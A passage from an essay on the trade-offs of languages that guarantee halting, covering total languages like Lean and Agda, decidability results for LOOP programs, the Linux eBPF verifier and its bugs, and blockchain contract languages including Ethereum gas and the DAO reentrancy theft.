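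Lean also accepts functions like "power" above if it has a proof that some quantity shrinks with every call. For "power", the proof is that n/2 is less than n when n is positive. Agda and Rocq allow this too. Turner considered this option but rejected it because beginners would have to write proofs along with their programs. Lean also lets programmers skip the termination check by marking a function as "partial". The function then runs normally, but proofs can't use its definition. Lean also requires evidence that the function's result type has at least one value, so a partial function can't prove the false statement, which has no values.

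### What a guarantee of halting leaves undecided

Rice had already shown that some questions remain undecidable even when every program halts. A simple construction makes it clear why.

For any Turing machine M started on a blank tape and any whole number t, let f(t) be 1 if M has halted within t steps, and 0 otherwise. Simulating t steps of M is enough to compute f(t), so f is total whether or not M ever halts. It is even primitive recursive. *Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer*, by the programmer matklad, shows how to write the simulation. One number represents the machine's state, and two more represent the tape to the left and right of the current square. Each step of M is then simple arithmetic on these three numbers, and the program repeats it t times.

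The function f is always 0 exactly when M never halts. An algorithm that could decide whether any given total program always returns 0 would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. It follows that no algorithm can decide whether two total programs compute the same function, since one of the two could be the program that always returns 0.

The same construction applies to the safe. On its t-th request, a server runs M for t steps, opens the safe if M has halted, and otherwise replies "not yet". This server satisfies Turner's rules because each reply takes a finite amount of work. Whether it will ever open the safe is undecidable in general. Disconnecting the server from the safe would prevent it from opening the safe, but that works equally well in a Turing-complete language.

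Some non-trivial semantic properties that are undecidable for general programs, by Rice's theorem, become decidable when every program halts. For example, one can check whether a program returns 7 on input 3 by running it on 3 and waiting for the result. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) determines exactly which properties of primitive recursive functions are decidable from their programs, and extends the result to any class of total functions whose programs a machine can list.

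A program's length, as well as its outputs on a few inputs, can help decide what properties its function has. Hoyrup gives the example of a property that a function f has if it is always 0, or if its first non-zero output is at some input n and a program of fewer than log₂ n bits agrees with f up to and including n. To decide this for a program of L bits, one can run it on every input up to 2ᴸ. If a non-zero output turns up, one can test all the programs that are short enough, since there are finitely many and they all halt. If every output is 0, the property holds, because either f is always 0 or its first non-zero output is at some n above 2ᴸ, in which case the program itself has fewer than log₂ n bits. Outputs alone could never settle the question for the function that is always 0. However, the property is artificial, and the questions people usually want answered, such as whether an output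 ever breaks a rule, are mostly undecidable.

### Where decidability begins

In *The complexity of loop programs*, Meyer and Ritchie (1967) studied a language that can be used to find how weak a language must be before an algorithm can determine whether two programs do the same thing. A LOOP program works on registers that hold whole numbers. It can copy one register to another, add one to a register, set a register to zero, or repeat a block of instructions. "LOOP X" repeats the block as many times as the number X holds when the loop begins, even if X changes later. A loop that adds one to X on each pass therefore doubles X and stops. LOOP programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions.

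Meyer and Ritchie showed that how deeply a program's loops are nested limits how long it can run. Let x be the largest input and k the number of instructions. With loops but no nesting, the running time is at most 2ᵏ·x. With loops two deep, the bound comes from applying the function 2ˣ to the input k times, and with loops three deep it involves towers of exponents whose height depends on the input. These bounds soon become too large to be useful. If a program needs the time that seven levels allow, they wrote, it "might just as well contain an infinite loop", because for inputs larger than two it would outlast the Milky Way.

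Tsichritzis (1970), in *The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs*, proved that equivalence is already undecidable for programs with loops nested two deep. Two levels are enough to express the function f from above, because an outer loop can count the steps of a simple machine and unnested loops inside it can carry out each step. Comparing f with the program that always returns 0 is as hard as the halting problem.

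For programs without nested loops, Tsichritzis found an algorithm that decides equivalence. Hunt, Constable and Sahni (1980), in *On the Computational Complexity of Program Scheme Equivalence*, proved the problem NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. But programs without nested loops can't even multiply two inputs. Each step raises the largest number in the registers by at most one, and the number of steps is at most a constant times the largest input, so the output can't grow as fast as x·y. In this family of languages, a designer who wants equivalence to be decidable has to give up multiplication, which is a far greater restriction than giving up infinite loops.

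A program that is guaranteed to halt may still run for a billion years, which a user can't tell from running forever. Matklad concludes that people who ask for a language that isn't Turing-complete usually want some other property, such as the same result on every machine or no access to files and passwords. If they want to limit running time, a step budget is enough. Ethereum uses one, called gas, in a language with unrestricted loops.

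### The functions that go missing

The price of totality starts with a short argument, which Turner gives in the 2006 paper. Suppose that L is a total language. Its compiler can tell which texts are valid programs, so one can list all the L programs that take a whole number and return one. Let h(n) be the n-th program on the list, and define

g(n) = h(n)(n) + 1.

Let L be a language in which every program halts, and suppose an algorithm can list all the programs in L that take a number and return a number. Define g(n) as the result of running the n-th program on n and adding one. This computation always halts because every program in L does, but no program in L computes g. If the k-th program did, g(k) would equal g(k) + 1. So for every such language, there is a total computable function that it can't express. Adding g to L gives a larger language, but the same argument produces another function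 that the larger language can't express.

No compiler could enforce the rules of a language that contained every total program and no others. If one could, it could be used to list the programs, and by the same argument g would be missing from the language. Turner (1995) presented this as a choice between security and universality. A language can guarantee that all its programs halt, or it can express every program that halts along with some that don't.

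Most of the missing functions are of little practical interest. Matklad proves that if an algorithm's running time stays below some primitive recursive bound, the function it computes is primitive recursive. This includes algorithms that take 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, which are far too slow to be usable. So if no LOOP program can express a function, computing it takes longer, on some inputs, than any bound a LOOP program can compute. The standard example is Ackermann's function, and even that can be written in System T, because functions there can take other functions as inputs.

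### Longer programs

A total language can also require much longer programs than a Turing-complete one for the functions it does express. This is the Blum size theorem, named after the computer scientist Manuel Blum. Harper (2014) revived it in *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* because it is an exact result about program length in a debate that otherwise tends to rely on opinion and attitude.

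Let L be a total language, and choose any computable rate of growth b, for instance b(k) = 2 to the power of 2ᵏ. The theorem says that some total function has a program of length s in a Turing-complete language, while every L program for the same function is longer than b(s). To find one, choose a large number k and write a program in the Turing-complete language that does the following on input n:

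1. It computes m = b(k).
2. It runs every L program of length at most m on the input n. There are finitely many of these, and they all halt.
3. It returns one more than the largest result.

The output differs from that of every L program of length m or less, so any L program for this function must be longer than m. The program just described consists of an interpreter for L, a routine for b and the digits of k. The interpreter and the routine have fixed lengths, and k has only about log k digits, so for large enough k the program's length s is less than k. Then b(s) is less than b(k) = m.

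If L can add one and find the larger of two numbers, a program in L can also compute this function, but it must contain all the short programs in full and combine their results, which makes it enormously long.

The theorem proves that such functions exist, but it doesn't measure how much longer ordinary programs become. For "power", the addition was a list of binary digits. The short program in the proof halts only because every program in L halts, and the proof indicates that it is shorter because it doesn't have to contain a reason for that fact. A program in a total language has to be written so that the compiler can verify that it halts. For some programs, the reason can't be given in the language. McBride notes that in every total language it is possible to write termination claims that can't be proved in that language, including the claim that its own evaluator always finishes.

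### Can a total language interpret itself?

The only missing function that programmers are likely to want is L's interpreter, which can run any L program on any input. Computing g requires little more than this, so if L could express its own interpreter, it could also express g. Turner (1995) thought that programmers could accept this limitation. One can write the interpreter for L in a slightly stronger total language, the interpreter for that language in a still stronger one, and so on. L could still contain its own compiler, because a compiler only translates programs and doesn't have to run them.

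It therefore came as a surprise when Brown and Palsberg (2016), in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, presented a self-interpreter for System F-omega, a total language with an elaborate type system. They explain that the classical argument needs a program that receives its own representation both as the program to run and as the input. In F-omega, the type of a representation depends on the type of the program it represents, and the type checker can reject this double use, which prevents the contradiction.

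How much this achieves depends on what counts as an interpreter. In Brown and Palsberg's definition, an interpreter turns the representation of a program back into the program. Two conditions exclude the most obvious cheats: a representation must be fully evaluated, and different programs must have different representations. Andrej Bauer (2016), in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, observed that almost any total language with numbers and pairs can meet these conditions. One could represent a program by pairing its position in a list of all programs with its fully evaluated form. The position makes the representation unique, and the interpreter only has to return the second half of the pair, because the program was already evaluated when the pair was made. Bauer admitted that this abuses the definition. Brown and Palsberg's own interpreter has a good structure that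 this kind lacks, and Bauer asked for a definition that would capture the difference.

Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, studied the usual kind of interpreter, which receives a program as text, checks its types and reports an error if they don't match. All representations then have the same type, and a program can receive its own text twice. They proved that F-omega has no interpreter of this kind if it also has a function that combines the texts of a program and its input, which in practice means little more than joining two strings. The old theorem therefore still holds for interpreters in the ordinary sense.

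In *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*, Greg Brown (2024) wrote a System T program that can evaluate other System T programs if it is also given a number at least as large as the number of steps required. The program takes up 336 kibibytes even in condensed form. No System T program can calculate a large enough number for every input, because adding that calculation to Brown's program would produce an unrestricted interpreter, which Bauer had proved impossible.

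### Leaving the running to someone else

McBride, who favours total languages, thinks that their supporters concede too much when they say these languages lose Turing-completeness. A total language can describe any computation, and the difficulty arises only when a program must be guaranteed to return the result.

The construction treats a recursive call as a request. Given an input, a program returns either an answer or a request for its result on another input, with instructions for continuing from that result. The program doesn't carry out the request, so its definition isn't recursive and Agda accepts it. For a Turing machine, the input is the current state and tape. If the state is a halting state, the program returns the tape as its answer. Otherwise it requests the result for the configuration one step later. This works for every Turing machine, including those that never halt.

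McBride then gives several ways to carry out the requests in Agda. One takes a supply of "petrol" and uses one unit for each recursive call, returning the answer if the machine halts in time and reporting failure if the petrol runs out. Another produces codata, in this case a stream of "later" signals that may or may not end in an answer. The user can continue or stop the program after each signal, so it is at least guaranteed to respond to a keyboard interrupt. If a programmer can prove that the chain of calls is finite for every input, a further construction turns the description into an ordinary total function, and fusc can be made total again in this way.

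One could object that, strictly speaking, Agda still isn't Turing-complete, because something outside the language has to keep running the next step. McBride accepts this but thinks it mainly shows that it is careless to label languages as Turing-complete or not without saying what runs their programs. On this view, total and partial languages can do the same things but differ in what they can guarantee.

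In Agda, a function's type shows users what is guaranteed. A function whose type is "number" will return a number, whereas one whose type is a stream of "later" signals is guaranteed only to keep responding. Programs of the second kind can carry out any computation when run in an environment that keeps requesting the next signal. Agda guarantees that the next signal will arrive, but determining whether an answer will ever follow is again the halting problem.

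## The Linux kernel's checker for eBPF programs

Like the compiler of a total language, the Linux kernel rejects eBPF programs unless it can establish that they halt. The kernel is the part of the operating system that controls a computer's memory and hardware. Users can extend it with small eBPF programs, which they usually compile from C or Rust. eBPF is an instruction set that began as a way to filter network packets. Companies now use it to balance traffic between servers, enforce network policies and decide which task a processor runs next.

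A program inside the kernel can be very fast because it can handle a packet before the rest of the system processes it. In a test from *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025), an eBPF cache let the server program Memcached answer about five times as many requests per second. But a simple mistake in kernel code can crash the whole machine, so the kernel checks every eBPF program with a verifier before running it.

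The verifier's specification is narrow. A program must halt, access only the memory it has permission to use, release any locks it takes, stay within a small stack and avoid undefined operations. It doesn't have to do anything useful, so a firewall that discards every packet can pass. Jia and colleagues explain that the verifier is meant to catch mistakes more than attacks. Linux once let ordinary users load eBPF programs, but its developers have moved away from this, partly because new flaws in the verifier kept appearing.

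### How the verifier works

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, the verifier simulates the program along every path from its first instruction. For each register (a slot that holds one 64-bit value), it records whether the content is a number or a pointer to a particular region of memory. For a number, it also records the smallest and largest possible values and any bits whose value is certain. If the program tests whether a number is greater than 8, the minimum becomes 9 on one path and the maximum becomes 8 on the other. The verifier accepts a memory access only if every address in the recorded range is permitted.

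This method, called abstract interpretation, handles a set of values in one simulated run. It is sound as long as the recorded set contains every value that can occur, but incomplete because the set may also contain values that can't occur.

Thirty branches in a row can produce more than a billion paths, so the verifier also prunes paths. When it reaches an instruction again, it compares the current state with earlier states there. If the rest of the program was safe with any number from 0 to 100 in a register, it is also safe with a number from 10 to 20, so the verifier can stop checking that path. It ignores registers that the rest of the program never reads, which makes more states match.

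The verifier examines at most a million instructions per program, counting an instruction again each time a path reaches it, and rejects the program if that isn't enough to finish checking it. It also limits the number of branches, nested calls and stored states. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, the only way to find out whether the verifier will accept a program is to try to load it.

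### A safe program that fails

Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example of a program that writes two records, called stack traces, one after the other into a buffer of 800 bytes. In simplified form:

```
n = get_stack(buffer, 800)
if n < 0: stop
get_stack(buffer + n, 800 - n)
```

The first call writes at most 800 bytes and returns the number written, n, or a negative number if there was an error. The second call starts where the first one stopped and may use the remaining 800 − n bytes. It can never write past the end, because n + (800 − n) = 800.

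The verifier rejects the program. After the test in the second line, it records that n is between 0 and 800, and therefore that 800 − n is also between 0 and 800. It stores these as separate ranges and does not record that one value determines the other. Adding the two maximums gives 1,600, far beyond the end of the buffer.

A programmer can satisfy the range check by giving each record a fixed allowance:

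```
n = get_stack(buffer, 400)
if n < 0: stop
get_stack(buffer + n, 400)
```

Now n is at most 400, so the separate ranges are enough to show that the second record ends at byte 800 or earlier. But the new program cuts off any record longer than 400 bytes, even when the other record leaves plenty of room.

This is an everyday example of Reading 4, though undecidability isn't the immediate cause. The original program has no loops, and n has only 801 acceptable values, so an algorithm could try them all. The verifier uses ranges because it must work quickly on every program, and tracking relations between registers takes more computation.

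Jia and colleagues collected 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects had made to safe programs solely to get them past the verifier. In 27 cases, the developers split up or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. In another 22, they had to influence the compiler's choice of instructions. For instance, the networking project Cilium used a field that the kernel declares as a 32-bit number but that represents a pointer. The compiler copied it with a 32-bit instruction, so the verifier classified the copy as an ordinary number, and the program could no longer use it to access memory. Cilium's developers solved this by writing a few lines of assembly code.

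The sample consists only of rejections, so it can't show how common they are. Huang and Payer (2025) came closer to measuring this, finding that between 1.62 and 3.74 percent of the memory operations in public eBPF programs could not be comprehensively proved safe. Even one such operation is enough to stop a program from loading.

### Getting loops back

The verifier first appeared in 2014 in Linux 3.18. It allowed no loops until Linux 5.3, in 2019. According to eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF*, programmers had to make the compiler repeat the loop's body once for each iteration, which was possible only if they knew the number of iterations in advance.

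Linux 5.3 introduced support for bounded loops, which the verifier checks by simulating every iteration. A loop with up to 100 iterations and a body of 20 instructions can therefore use up thousands of the one million instructions the verifier is allowed to process. If a program scans a packet whose length is a 16-bit number, the verifier may have to simulate 65,535 iterations and exceed that limit. Programmers usually avoid this by scanning only the first 100 bytes or so, but the program then misses anything later in the packet.

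Later versions of the kernel avoided simulating every iteration of a loop. Version 5.17 added bpf_loop, a kernel function that runs a piece of code up to about 8 million times. It works much like Meyer and Ritchie's LOOP instruction, with the kernel counting the iterations. If each iteration took a microsecond, a full loop would occupy a processor for about eight seconds.

Linux 6.4 added iterators, which supply one item at a time until none are left. The verifier checks both the case where there is another item and the case where the items have run out. If an iteration leads back to a state that an earlier one already covers, further iterations can't produce anything new, so the loop body is safe however many times it runs. The verifier relies on the kernel's own iterator function to run out of items eventually, because this check doesn't prove that the loop ends.

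In *bpf: Introduce may_goto instruction* (March 2024), the kernel developer Alexei Starovoitov added an instruction that normally only counts down a hidden counter. When the counter reaches zero, the instruction jumps out of the loop. This step budget lets the verifier accept a loop even if nobody can prove that it would end by itself, but the loop may stop before it has finished its work.

### Simulating a universal machine

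Isovalent, the company behind Cilium, announced at the KubeCon conference in Paris that eBPF is Turing-complete. Its engineers had programmed Conway's Game of Life in eBPF. The game uses simple rules to update a grid of live and dead cells step by step. On an unlimited grid, suitable starting patterns can simulate any Turing machine.

Isovalent's demonstration code, *Conway's Game Of Life in eBPF*, uses a network event to start the game and a kernel timer to run the program repeatedly. The grid stays in memory between runs. The verifier guarantees that each run halts, and the timer, which is outside the program, supplies the unlimited repetition. McBride's streams of "later" signals divide the work in the same way.

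The grid is finite, like the memory of any real computer, but the safety guarantee still holds, which matters more for the trade-off. No run can write outside its permitted memory, whatever pattern the game computes. The case resembles the universal program with the cut wire, and it counts against Reading 2 if the verifier is correct.

### Errors in the verifier

Errors in the verifier's range-tracking code, which took up roughly 2,100 lines in Linux 5.19, have caused several serious security vulnerabilities. If the range recorded for a register omits a value that the register can hold, the verifier may approve an access to memory that the program should not be able to reach.

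*Verifying the Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues, 2023) presents Agni, a tool that looks for such errors. For each arithmetic or branch instruction, the verifier has a routine that takes the ranges of possible register values before the instruction and computes the ranges after it. Agni translates the routine's C code into a logical formula. A solver then searches for values that lie within the initial ranges but give a result outside the computed range. If none exist, the routine is sound. Whether such values exist is decidable because registers have a fixed number of bits.

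"Verifying the Verifier: eBPF Range Analysis Verification" reports that Agni, a tool that checks the soundness of the verifier's range analysis, found 27 previously unknown bugs when run on 16 kernel versions from 4.14 to 5.19. Unrelated changes had since fixed all of them. For about 97 percent of the failed checks, Agni also constructed an eBPF program of at most three instructions in which an actual value did not match what the verifier had recorded. A talk on Agni at the 2023 Linux Plumbers Conference reported that the range analysis was sound in versions 5.13 to 5.19.

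*Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) describes six routines in Linux 5.19 that were unsound on their own. They did no harm because another step always adjusted the ranges first and never passed them a range that would have caused an error. A later change to that step could have exposed the fault.

Agni originally took between hours and weeks to check one kernel version. By the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference, the team had reduced this to minutes in most cases, and Rutgers University's *Verifying the eBPF Verifier in the Linux Kernel with Agni* reports that Agni is now part of the kernel's regular automated tests. Agni only checks how the verifier tracks values, and a proof for the entire verifier remains a goal. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) calls that a huge undertaking, because the verifier supports so many features and changes with every release.

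Even within the range analysis, the proof did not reveal a problem that caused false rejections for years. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a register whose recorded range is 0 to 15 but whose bits show that it holds exactly 15. A test of whether the register is at most 10 must therefore fail. An older verifier used only the range to evaluate the test, so it explored the impossible path, where it combined "at most 10" with "at least 15". When it detected the contradiction, it reset the register to "any value" and continued. It could then reject a safe program because of code that would never run.

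Agni's soundness condition covers only values that can occur, so it held trivially on impossible paths, which have no such values. In one incident, Cilium's valid programs failed to load after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster of machines lost its network connections. The 2026 work adds a quick test for contradictory records, which lets the verifier drop impossible paths with an average performance loss of 1.48 percent. The kernel's developers have adopted one part of this work.

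### Letting users supply the proof

A more powerful tool can easily handle the 800-byte example, but a solver capable of this can have more than 500,000 lines of code, all of which the kernel would have to trust. Sun (2025), in *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, proposed running the solver outside the kernel and having it send in a proof. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with evidence that it is safe.

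The ordinary verifier still does most of the checking. When it can't approve an access, it goes back over the instructions that led there and writes down exact formulas for the registers involved. It then pauses while an external solver tries to refute the claim that the program can reach this point and that the access is unsafe. If the solver finds a refutation, a checker in the kernel tests each step, and the verifier resumes with the better information. For the two stack traces, the refutation takes 33 steps and 852 bytes, and its central step is cancelling n and −n.

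With this system, called BCF, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took just under three seconds to check. Nobody has to trust the solver, because the check should reject a wrong proof.

The checker has only about 5,000 lines of code, but Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it while trying to prove a replacement correct. It did not check some steps at all, and one of its rules was valid for ordinary whole numbers but not for the computer's fixed-size numbers, where a large product can wrap round to a negative number. Cai and colleagues forged proofs that the kernel accepted and that would have let unsafe programs pass, so the attempt to accept more safe programs had weakened the protection against unsafe ones.

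Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid refutations, uses memory safely and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. It loaded the same 1,226 of 1,588 real program files as BCF's checker and was 1.3 times as fast overall. Linking the C code to its specification took 52,398 lines of proof, and the bounds on time and memory took another 12,863. The guarantee assumes that the verifier has produced the right statement to refute, so an error there could still let an unsafe program through.

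### Doing without the verifier

Jia and colleagues' system, Rex, drops the verifier. Programmers write extensions in a restricted form of Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most memory errors, and the kernel checks the rest while the extension runs. For example, an attempt to read beyond the end of an array stops the extension. A timer stops any extension that runs for too long, and the kernel then releases any locks and other resources the extension held.

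Rex therefore has no limit on a program's size or complexity. The Memcached extension, which its original developers had to split into seven eBPF programs, became simpler and shrank from 513 lines of C to 326 lines of Rust. The Rex version handled 1.98 million requests per second on eight cores, compared with 1.92 million for the eBPF version. Some operations were slower. For example, taking and releasing a lock took 183 nanoseconds instead of 130.

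One drawback is that the kernel's safety now depends on the Rust compiler, which is larger than the verifier. A programming error may also go undetected until the extension is in use. The kernel then removes the extension, along with any others that share its data, and the service it provided stops. The timer also cannot interrupt an extension that is handling a hardware interrupt, so Jia and colleagues leave those extensions, which are usually small and simple, to eBPF.

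## Blockchain contracts: Bitcoin Script, Ethereum and their successors

A public blockchain is a shared record of payments that thousands of computers, called nodes, keep and check. Payments can depend on small programs, so nodes have to run code written by strangers to check the payments. A program that never finished would tie up the whole network. Bitcoin's designers prevented this by leaving loops out of its language, while Ethereum's designers allowed loops but charged users for every step a program runs.

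### Two ways to make strangers' code stop

A Bitcoin Script program sets the conditions for spending a sum of bitcoin, such as signatures from two of its three owners. A node runs the script from beginning to end without jumping back, so a script of 200 instructions takes at most 200 steps. The node can therefore calculate an upper limit on the computation before running the script. According to *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023), developers broadly accept that scripts must terminate, because attackers could otherwise overload the nodes.

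Ethereum's programs, called smart contracts, can hold money, store data and call one another. Their instruction set includes a jump to an earlier point in the program. With unlimited time and memory it would be Turing-complete, since a contract could store a Turing machine's tape and jump back after each step. To prevent endless runs, Ethereum makes each instruction use up some gas and requires the sender of a transaction to limit the gas it may use.

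The shortest endless loop on Ethereum has three instructions: a marker, an instruction that loads the marker's position, and a jump to that position. In the price list Ethereum used for its first decade, these cost 1, 3 and 8 units of gas, or 12 units per pass. Suppose a transaction runs this loop with a limit of 100,000 units. The transaction itself costs 21,000, and the remaining 79,000 cover 6,583 full passes. The last 4 units pay for the marker and the load but not the jump, so execution stops. The nodes undo any changes the transaction made, but the sender still pays for all 100,000 units. At a price of one hundred-millionth of an ether (Ethereum's currency) per unit, the failed call costs 0.001 ether.

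In every Ethereum contract, each instruction uses at least one unit of gas, except those that end a run, and calls to other contracts draw on the same supply. A transaction with a limit of g units must therefore stop within about g steps, so nobody has to determine whether its loops would have ended without the limit. Programmers use the same kind of step budget in total languages, but here the transaction's sender chooses its size.

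The limit applies to each transaction, but a computation can continue in the next one. *Self-Reproducing Coins as Universal Turing Machine* (2018) uses this to build a universal Turing machine on a blockchain whose scripts have no unbounded loops. Bitcoin might allow something similar if it adopted recursive covenants, which are conditions that each owner of a coin must pass on to the next. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* does not regard this as a problem, because every transaction needs a fee and space in a block, and a node never has to do infinite work in a finite time. The repetition comes from outside the program, as in the eBPF Game of Life, which a kernel timer kept going.

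### The DAO theft

The DAO was an investment fund run by an Ethereum contract. *Code Cloning in Smart Contracts* (2020) reports that it launched with 150 million dollars from the public. In June 2016 an attacker took 3.6 million ether from it, worth about 50 million dollars at the time, according to *Security Vulnerabilities in Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2025). The faulty part worked roughly like this:

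```
withdraw():
    amount = balance[caller]
    send amount to caller
    balance[caller] = 0
```

The problem is in the third line. On Ethereum, sending money to a contract can also run that contract's code, and the code can call `withdraw` again before the last line sets the balance to zero.

*Online Detection of Effectively Callback Free Objects with Applications to Smart Contracts* (2018) illustrates the attack with a fund that holds 200 ether, of which 100 belong to the attacker. The attacker calls withdraw and receives 100 ether. Receiving the ether runs the attacker's code, which calls withdraw again. The attacker's recorded balance is still 100, so the fund sends its other 100 ether. The attacker's code then stops calling withdraw, and the inner call, followed by the outer call, sets the balance to zero and returns.

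Every call halted without failing. The attacker needed the transaction to end normally, because the nodes would have undone the payments if it had run out of gas. Gas guaranteed that the program would stop, but the specification should also have required that nobody could withdraw more than they owned.

*eThor* (2020) traces the theft to the contract's lack of a more general property called single-entrancy. A contract is re-entered if someone calls it while an earlier call to it is still running. It is single-entrant if a call that re-enters it can't make any further calls. The DAO violated this when the second withdrawal sent money, because sending money is a call.

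Another definition, effective callback freedom, requires every run with such callbacks to have the same result as some run without them. Two withdrawals in a row without callbacks would pay the attacker 100 ether and then nothing, so no callback-free run could have emptied the fund.

Both properties concern sequences of calls because a single withdrawal is harmless. It pays the right amount and then clears the balance. The fault appears only when a second withdrawal begins before the first has ended. *Type-Confusion Security* (2026) therefore defines security against these attacks over lists of call and return events, and restricts which calls may occur before a trusted function has returned.

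*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2021) notes that effective callback freedom has been proved undecidable, so a sound checker for it must reject some contracts that have the property. Repairing this contract is much easier, because setting the balance to zero before sending the money leaves nothing for a second call to withdraw.

Some writers blame Turing-completeness for the theft. HackerNoon's *Should Smart Contracts Be Non Turing Complete* includes it among flaws that exist only because Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, is Turing-complete. But Shishkin points out in *Debugging Smart Contract's Business Logic Using Symbolic Model Checking* (2018) that The DAO's own code used no loops or recursion, and in the example a single callback is enough to steal the money. Banning loops but not callbacks would not have prevented the theft, whereas a Turing-complete language could have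 prevented it by banning callbacks. Attacks of this kind continued long after 2016. *Turn the Rudder* (2023) cites one that cost Fei Protocol 80 million dollars in 2022.

### How many contracts used loops

If few contracts need loops, leaving them out of a language restricts few contracts. Jansen, Hdhili and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Do Smart Contract Languages Need to Be Turing Complete?* by examining the source code of contracts already on Ethereum and classifying each contract by the kind of control flow it used. Their references suggest that they collected the code from Etherscan, a website where developers publish it, and searched the text for particular patterns.

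HackerNoon gives the sample as 53,575 contracts. Of these, 24.8 percent used for-loops, 3.6 percent used recursion, and 6.9 percent used some other form of control flow that usually requires a Turing-complete language. Together these make up 35.3 percent, so almost two thirds of the contracts used none of them. *What Government by Algorithm Might Look Like* (Tagiew, 2020) reports the same percentage for a sample of 53,757. Jansen and colleagues concluded that most deployed contracts did not need a Turing-complete language.

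This measurement covers Ethereum in the late 2010s, and only contracts whose developers had published the code. Shishkin got a lower figure in July 2018, when 23 percent of 27,341 published contracts used some form of iteration.

A contract can use loops without needing a Turing-complete language. For example, a for-loop that pays ten people could be written as a LOOP program. In *Demystifying Loops in Smart Contracts*, Mariano, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied the loops in more than 20,000 Solidity contracts and designed a small language for summarising common patterns. This language could summarise at least 56 percent of the loops, and 81 percent of those summaries were exactly equivalent to the original loops.

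However, a count of contracts may understate how much the network depends on loops. Rautenberg and Rezabek (2022) criticize Turing-completeness in *A Case Study of Security Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts*, but they point out that many loop-free contracts could rely on a few with loops.

### Simplicity and Clarity

*Simplicity* (O'Connor, 2017) proposed a blockchain language without loops or recursion. Every input and output has a fixed maximum size. A tool can calculate an upper bound on a program's running time by adding the bounds for parts that run in sequence and taking the larger bound where the program branches. O'Connor also defined the language's meaning formally in the proof assistant Coq, so users can prove further properties of their programs.

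Simplicity, a language developed by Blockstream, can express any function from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of outputs. In a discussion published by the company, Andrew Poelstra claimed more broadly that Simplicity can handle every computation that eventually finishes. This is true if the size of the input is fixed in advance, because the function is then a finite table, but it is not true for inputs of every size, because every total language leaves out some total functions. This limit matters little for contracts, because a transaction has a limited size, but a program that avoids loops by repeating instructions can become very long.

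Blockstream launched Simplicity on 31 July 2025 on Liquid, a separate network linked to Bitcoin. This was the language's first production deployment, according to The Defiant's *Blockstream Launches Simplicity Bringing Smart Contracts to Bitcoin via Liquid*. Simplicity also has no shared data that programs can change while they run, which protects against a theft like The DAO's more directly than the lack of loops does. Writing Simplicity is like writing assembly code, according to Kanjalkar (2025) in *Writing Simplicity Programs with SimplicityHL*, so developers can use a more readable language that compiles to it. The next goal at launch was a Bitcoin test network, according to CryptoSlate's *Blockstream enables smart contract programmability on Bitcoin via Simplicity on Liquid Network*.

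Clarity, the contract language of the Stacks blockchain, has been in production since 2021 and is less restrictive. Its contracts can store data between transactions and loop over lists that have a declared maximum length, but they cannot use recursion or re-entry. Stacks' *Understanding Clarity's Decidability* explains that these rules make it possible to calculate the cost of a call before running it. The page contrasts this with GovernMental, an Ethereum contract that had to clear its records before it could pay out. The records grew so large that clearing them took more gas than a block allowed, so every attempt ran out of gas and halted without paying. In Clarity, the developer would have to set a maximum length for the records or let users process their own entries one at a time.

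Clarity's rules guarantee that each call to a contract halts at a known maximum cost, but Stacks overstates this when it claims that developers can predict a contract's behaviour with certainty. Predicting whether a contract will ever make a particular payment, over any number of calls, can be as hard as predicting what a Turing machine will do, up to the limits of the contract's storage.

### The case for general loops

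Ethereum's designers considered leaving loops out. HackerNoon quotes them as admitting that only one of the contracts they had thought of needed a loop, which 26 copies of one line could replace. They kept loops because a program without them can still take a huge amount of computation. Suppose contract 0 calls contract 1 twice, contract 1 calls contract 2 twice, and so on up to contract 50. None of the contracts has a loop, but one call to contract 0 makes contract 50 run 2⁵⁰ times, or about a thousand trillion.

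If each contract's code specifies which contract it calls, a checker can calculate this number by doubling it at each level, and refuse the call. But an Ethereum contract can choose which contract to call at run time, so a checker may not be able to calculate the total in advance. A network that allows this needs a limit on running time whether or not it allows loops, and loops can't make a transaction run past that limit.

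Loops also let a developer write one program for lists of any length, and the same contract can process longer lists if the network later raises its gas limit. Gas charges for the steps a program actually takes, whereas a bound calculated in advance has to allow for the program's most expensive path. However, users may find out only during a run that they have not supplied enough gas.

Gas makes contracts halt but doesn't make them correct. *Smart contracts* (ArthurB, 2016), written shortly after The DAO theft, defended the Tezos blockchain's approach, which combines Turing-complete contracts with a formally specified language and strict type checking. Developers can then try to prove that a particular contract is correct.

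### Move and its prover

Facebook, now Meta, developed the language Move for its planned digital currency, Diem. Move has general loops and recursion, and its designers built it together with the Move Prover, a tool for proving properties of individual contracts. Developers specify what each function must do and when it must fail. The prover translates the code and the specification into logical formulas, and a solver searches for a case where the code violates the specification.

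For a loop, the developer usually supplies an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and that every pass preserves. If a loop pays out money, for example, the invariant could be that the amount paid so far plus the amount remaining equals the original total. The prover only has to check that the invariant holds at the start and that an arbitrary pass preserves it, which proves it for any number of passes. The proof doesn't have to show that the loop ends, because execution stops when the gas runs out.

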